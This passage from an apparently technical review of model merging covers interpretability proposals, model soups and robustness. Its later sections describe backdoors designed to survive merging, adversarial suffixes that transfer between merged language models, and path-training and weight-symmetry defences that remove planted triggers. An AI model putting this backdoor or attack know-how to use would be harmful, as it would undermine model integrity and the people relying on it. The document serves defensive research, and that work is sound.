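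They also used the directions to find out what developers had trained three public models to do. From a million conversations, they collected those with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction, and had a language model describe what these had in common. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

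The directions didn't simply reflect the training data. Political content made up about 2 to 4% of a sample of the OLMo fine-tuning data, but no direction's description mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that a model can be trained on data without its behaviour changing much. The effect of the political content may instead have been spread over many weak directions, which the method ignores.

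WeightWatch avoids the problem of separate computations because it doesn't have to match a second trained network, but it does need the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same analysis to a model's weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. The emoji test shows that Qwen uses more emoji, but not that those 26 directions are responsible. Researchers could test this by using WeightWatch to subtract the directions from the activations while the model runs. If those directions are responsible, removing them should reduce emoji use more than removing 26 others of similar strength.

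### Khan and colleagues' proposals

Khan and colleagues propose several uses of merging in interpretability but don't test them. Their main argument for studying weights is that explanations based on activations depend on which inputs researchers use. Zhong and Raghunathan give an example from a benchmark for detecting concepts. When the share of examples containing a concept fell from 50% to 1%, sparse autoencoders' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, dropped from 0.70 to 0.24.

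In their survey, Khan and colleagues cite two existing uses of this kind. One study used task arithmetic to make language models forget memorised text, and another trained copies of a model to forget different parts of a dataset and then merged them. Both methods change a model's behaviour without anyone having to explain where the model stored the text.

The most specific proposal comes from Khan et al., who suggest aligning several language models with ZipIt! or optimal transport to find the sets of parameters responsible for toxic output. This might reveal common patterns in how the models are connected. It is unclear whether anyone has carried this out. Stoica et al. and Nasery et al. developed their partial merging methods on image models and measured accuracy, not the causes of a particular behaviour.

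The proposal is difficult to apply to either kind of model. Copies of one checkpoint share nearly all their units, so researchers would learn nothing specific about toxicity from a match. Zhu and colleagues found almost no matching units between independently trained language models. Instead of units, researchers would probably have to compare weight changes in the copies and directions in the independently trained models.

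Researchers would also need non-toxic models as a control, because two toxic models will share features for punctuation and grammar, and an alignment algorithm will match these too. The relevant features are those that match among toxic models but have no counterpart in the others. These may not exist, because two models can produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms, as Lubana and colleagues' image classifiers did. Merging two such models could give a third toxic model that contains both mechanisms, so its toxicity wouldn't show that the parents shared any toxic parameters.

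A convincing test would use some of the toxic models to find candidate parameters and hold out at least one other. Disabling the corresponding parameters in the held-out model should make it less toxic without making its other output worse. Disabling equally active parameters chosen at random should not have the same effect.

Another suggestion is to merge networks trained on different random subsets of the data to find the parameters that matter for the task regardless of the subset. This works only if averaging cancels what is specific to each training run. In the very wide networks that merge without alignment, averaging preserves both networks' computations, including the parts specific to each run. Before relying on this method, researchers would have to measure the cross terms between the networks, then disable the supposedly general parameters in a network trained on a new subset.

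Khan and colleagues also propose using the local shape of the loss landscape to predict whether a model is likely to memorise its training data. This doesn't assume that models share features, so finding that they compute separately wouldn't undermine it. The obvious test is to train copies of one model with some passages repeated many times and others shown once. The proposed measure should then predict which passages each copy can reproduce verbatim.

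Their last proposal is to split weight space into orthogonal directions for different tasks, as an alternative to sparse autoencoders trained on activations. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) does something similar to produce a better merged model. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the task vectors, with a penalty that pushes the learned directions towards orthogonality. It then merges the task vectors one learned feature at a time and converts the result back into weights. A feature that helps with merging might not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Researchers could test this by adding a single learned feature to the original checkpoint at several strengths and checking whether one identifiable behaviour changes while the rest stay the same.

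## What merging offers robustness research

A robust model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data. The difference can arise naturally, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to recognise sketches. Researchers call this distribution shift. An attacker can also cause it, either by making small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong (an adversarial input) or by planting a fault during training.

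Khan and colleagues expect merging to help with all of these. They also warn that models with similar representations are likely to have similar weaknesses.

### Averaging fine-tuned models

The case for averaging is that each training run learns some features that reflect the task and others that are accidents of that run. Averaging keeps a weight change that every run makes, but a change made by only one run in ten shrinks to a tenth of its size. If the features that recur are also the ones that hold up on new data, the merged model should be more robust than the originals.

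The best-known evidence comes from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, varying settings such as the learning rate. A uniform soup averages the weights of all the models. A greedy soup starts with the most accurate model, then adds each of the others, in order of accuracy, only if doing so doesn't lower the soup's accuracy on held-out images. The researchers tested both kinds of soup on ImageNet and on five shifted datasets, including sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions.

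| Model | ImageNet | Average of the shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single model with the best ImageNet accuracy | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Logit ensemble of all models | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The uniform soup beats the single model with the highest ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on the shifted data, but that model was not the most robust. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) tested 70 of the same fine-tuned models and found one that reached 50.7% on the shifted data, less than a percentage point below the uniform soup. Selecting by ImageNet accuracy would not have found this model, because it scored only 78.1% there. Much of the soup's advantage is therefore that it protects against choosing a fragile model.

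*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It combined ten small add-on networks, called adapters, for CLIP. The combination was about as accurate as the individual adapters on ordinary data, and it did well on shifted data, where the individual adapters varied a lot.

### Ensembles, smaller weights and the way back to the checkpoint

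A soup could also be robust because it behaves like an ensemble. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) splits the expected error of an average of M networks into four parts:

error ≈ bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance + locality

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of all possible training runs. Variance measures how much predictions differ between runs, and covariance measures how much the predictions of two runs deviate together. Locality grows with the distance between the networks' weights and their average. The first three terms are the same as for an ensemble.

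With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.2, averaging four networks reduces those two terms to a total of 0.4, and adding more networks can't reduce the total below 0.2. The bias doesn't change. Averaging therefore keeps the networks' common mistakes as well as their common features, and the gain comes from their differences.

Wortsman and colleagues found that pairs of models that made good ensembles also tended to make good soups. But soups aren't just cheap ensembles. Ensembles usually did slightly better on ImageNet, while soups did better on the shifted data. Ensembling also improves calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and souping did not have the same effect. For two networks mixed in proportions 1 − α and α, they derived an approximation for the difference in loss:

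soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½α(1 − α) × (disagreement − curvature)

Positive curvature, which means the loss is bowl-shaped along the line between the networks, favours the soup. Disagreement favours the ensemble, and is large when the networks' logits differ on inputs where the soup is unsure. Neither quantity measures what the networks represent.

Another explanation, which Wang and colleagues gave for merging in general, is that smaller weights make predictions more stable. Their bound on the size of a network's output grows exponentially with depth when weights are large. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes a related intuition that averaging moves a model towards flatter regions of the loss landscape, where a shift in the data does less harm.

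Averaging fine-tuned models also brings the result closer to the checkpoint they started from. The average of two equally long updates at right angles is 0.71 times as long as either one, and the average of ten such updates is 0.32 times as long as each. Since fine-tuning often makes a model less robust, moving part of the way back to the checkpoint could help even if the updates had nothing in common.

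### Getting the benefit from a single model

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested how much of a soup's benefit is available without a second model. Their method, MonoSoup, takes the difference between a layer's fine-tuned and original weights and splits it into strong and weak directions using singular values. It then multiplies the two parts by

λ_weak = ρ + (1 − ρ)c and λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak

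Here ρ is the squared ratio of the largest weak singular value to the largest one overall, and c is the size of the weak part divided by the size of the whole update. The coefficients are 0.52 and 0.48 for ρ = 0.04 and c = 0.5. They always lie between 0 and 1, so MonoSoup never enlarges any part of the update and always moves the model back towards the checkpoint.

MonoSoup made all 70 CLIP models more robust. Accuracy on the shifted data rose from 36.7% to 42.8% for the least robust model and from 50.7% to 50.9% for the most robust. MonoSoup uses only one run, so a good part of the benefit of merging must come from something other than averaging out random differences between runs. But the weakest models remained well below the uniform soup, which suggests that averaging over runs also helps.

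Both approaches produced small gains in language models. On GSM-Plus, a set of harder variations on school mathematics problems, a merge of two fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the better copy. Applying MonoSoup to one copy raised its score by 0.7 to 1.1 points.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that deleting the weak directions lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted data, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). Weight matching and CKA mostly reflect strong directions. If weak directions also matter in whole weight matrices, and not only in fine-tuning updates, two networks could look well matched by these measures and still differ in the features that make them robust.

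### Whether similar updates merge better

If soups work by reinforcing common features, models with similar updates should gain most from merging, but the evidence conflicts. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 pairs of the 70 models and found that only some well-aligned pairs improved on both ImageNet and the shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues had instead found larger gains when the two updates were closer to perpendicular.

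Wortsman and colleagues compared the merged model with the average of its parents, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared it with the better parent, which is a harder test. The later study also used a merging method called Model Stock, which multiplies the averaged update by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine between the two updates. The factor is 0.89 when c = 0.8 but 0.18 when c = 0.1. Merging a poorly aligned pair therefore produces a model close to the starting point, which is only 75.4% accurate on ImageNet, so part of the pattern comes from the merging method.

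Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They built a greedy soup by choosing models only by the similarity of their updates, and it did about as well as one built by choosing models by accuracy. Both findings could be right within limits, since the models must be compatible enough to average but different enough to make different mistakes.

### Adversarial inputs

Gains on naturally shifted data don't necessarily carry over to adversarial inputs, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues warn against assuming that theirs do. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) tested merged language models on adversarially altered text. A merge of a general model and a mathematics model lost only 3% of its score for judging sentiment, while a merge of mathematics and coding models lost 57% of its score for judging grammar. Losses across all the merges, including those that used the paper's own method, ranged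 from 1% to 99%, so merging alone doesn't make a model resistant to such attacks.

Merging can combine types of resistance that the parent models already have. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) started with an image classifier trained on adversarial inputs in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. They fine-tuned copies of it to resist two other kinds of change, in which the limit applies to the total alteration instead. By adjusting the mix of the models' weights, they could trade one kind of resistance for another without more training.

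Some mixtures beat the specialists. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of 90% of the original classifier and 10% of a fine-tuned copy was more robust than the original to the kind of attack the original was trained to resist. But the best mixture withstood all three kinds of attack on only 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three together. These models also shared a robust checkpoint, so their compatibility is weak evidence about independently trained networks.

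In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) joined two independently and adversarially trained networks by a curved path with low loss on ordinary images. The loss on adversarial images still rose between the ends, so the networks along the path were less robust than either original. A low barrier on ordinary data therefore doesn't guarantee that a merged network keeps the originals' robustness. Adversarially training the path itself could make it robust, but the robustness would then come from that training, not from merging.

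### Cleaning a model with a path

Averaging models doesn't always cancel what is unique to one of them. For example, a backdoor (a planted response to a secret trigger) can survive when a tampered model is merged with a clean one. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes backdoors designed to survive merging that still worked more than 90% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues removed backdoors by training a path between two tampered networks. The path is a Bézier curve,

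θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ_m + t²θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two networks' weights and θ_m is a third set, trained so that networks along the curve classify a small number of clean images correctly. Nothing in this training preserves the response to the trigger.

For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, path training with 2,500 clean images produced a network at t = 0.1 that was 88% accurate. The trigger worked on 1.1% of images, down from nearly 100%. Fine-tuning on the same images gave 84% accuracy, and the trigger worked on 1.5%. On photographs of house numbers, with 250 clean images, both methods gave 89% accuracy, but the trigger still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% after path training.

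Both networks had learned the same backdoor from the same tampered data. If averaging keeps what networks have in common, it would have kept the backdoor too, so the clean training must have removed it.

The method is less reliable when the user has only one tampered model and has to make the second by fine-tuning a copy. The two then lie in the same basin, and the backdoor can survive all along the path. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, solve this with permutation symmetry:

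1. Copy the tampered model and reorder the copy's units so that the two models' activations differ as much as possible. The copy still computes the same function, backdoor included.
2. Train a curve between the model and its copy on clean data, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that network's units to match the original model again, train a second curve between the two, and take the network at t = 0.4.
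4. Fine-tune the result slightly and repeat the procedure, usually for three rounds.

The first curve works because badly aligned copies interfere with each other, as networks A and B did in the first section. Mixing a model with its reordered copy disrupts both its normal behaviour and its backdoor, but training on clean data then restores only the normal behaviour. The second curve recovers more of the lost accuracy.

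In the table, each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the share of triggered images on which the backdoor worked.

| Trigger and dataset | No defence | Zhao and colleagues' path | Peng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch, CIFAR-10 | 92.6%, 88.7% | 92.2%, 7.6% | 89.2%, 1.9% |
| Faint overlay, CIFAR-10 | 93.7%, 99.6% | 93.2%, 99.0% | 90.1%, 10.5% |
| Small patch, ImageNet100 | 84.6%, 99.9% | 85.1%, 99.9% | 78.1%, 0.1% |
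| Faint overlay, ImageNet100 | 84.9%, 98.0% | 85.0%, 97.6% | 75.9%, 6.4% |

(ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.)

Peng and colleagues tested the method on eleven kinds of backdoor, including versions adapted to survive it, and reduced every backdoor's success rate to below 15%. The method also works without labels. On a tampered CLIP image encoder, it lowered the trigger's success rate from over 97% to below 2%, while Zhao and colleagues' path had almost no effect.

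The method lowers clean accuracy, typically by 2 to 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4 to 9 on ImageNet100. It also needs a lot of training. Three rounds with two curves each, at 200 passes per curve through 5% of the training data, process as many images as 60 passes through the full dataset.

Their theory provides less support than the measurements do. It proves that the reordering raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered images, which allows a higher loss but doesn't guarantee one.

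### Weaknesses that models have in common

Khan and colleagues are most concerned about models fine-tuned from one public checkpoint. Such models probably keep similar representations, so an attacker could use the public weights to develop adversarial inputs that also work on a private model. The similarity could also help an attacker copy a model's behaviour or find out whether its training data included a particular record. Khan and colleagues call for more research on protecting openly released models.

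They also suggest that hospitals could merge separately trained models instead of pooling patient records, but they acknowledge that shared weights can leak private data too.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) supports the warning about checkpoints with evidence from language models. It reports that attacks on merged models carry over well to other merges built on the same pretrained model, but much less to merges built on a different one.

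Models without a common checkpoint can still share weaknesses. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 image-classifier architectures by how well adversarial inputs made for one network fool another. Changing the starting weights or training settings affected this similarity less than changing the architecture. Zhao and colleagues found that ensembling networks from their paths gave little protection, which they attribute to adversarial inputs carrying over between similar models.

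Such results show that networks function similarly on certain inputs, but not that their hidden features match. Networks A and C from the discussion of "the same features" would make the same mistakes for inputs between −2 and 2, although their hidden features differ.

Adversarial training seems to make different networks' representations more alike. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tested whether input changes that leave one network's representation unchanged also leave another's unchanged. Adversarial training increased this agreement in every layer of two ResNet-18s, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100. It also produced high agreement between ResNets and VGGs in the layer before the output. Agreement was lower between an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one.

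Part of this increase occurs because the training teaches every network to ignore the same kind of small change. Jones and colleagues went further in 2022, concluding that similarity between architectures increases with robustness. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) re-examines that claim. If robust networks are more alike, they may be easier to merge, but they are also more likely to share any remaining weaknesses.

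### Which benefits need common features

Peng and colleagues' method for removing backdoors needs only one model and a reordered copy of it, so it would work just as well if independently trained networks had no features in common. Soups depend on common features that the models inherit from their checkpoint. Once the weights are compatible, much of the gain comes from differences between the models and from moving back towards the checkpoint. Even a merge that keeps two computations separate should be about as robust as an ensemble, because it makes nearly the same predictions.

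Khan and colleagues' warning holds only if models behave alike, which is more likely if they share features. They also hope to use merging to find the parts of a model that make it vulnerable, which would further require the matched parts to do the same job in each model.

Very wide networks can be merged with or without matching, so researchers could use them to measure how much common features add to robustness. They could merge the same independently trained networks both ways and compare each result with the logit ensemble on shifted and adversarial images. If only the matched merge were more robust than the ensemble, a likely reason would be that matching lined up the networks' features.
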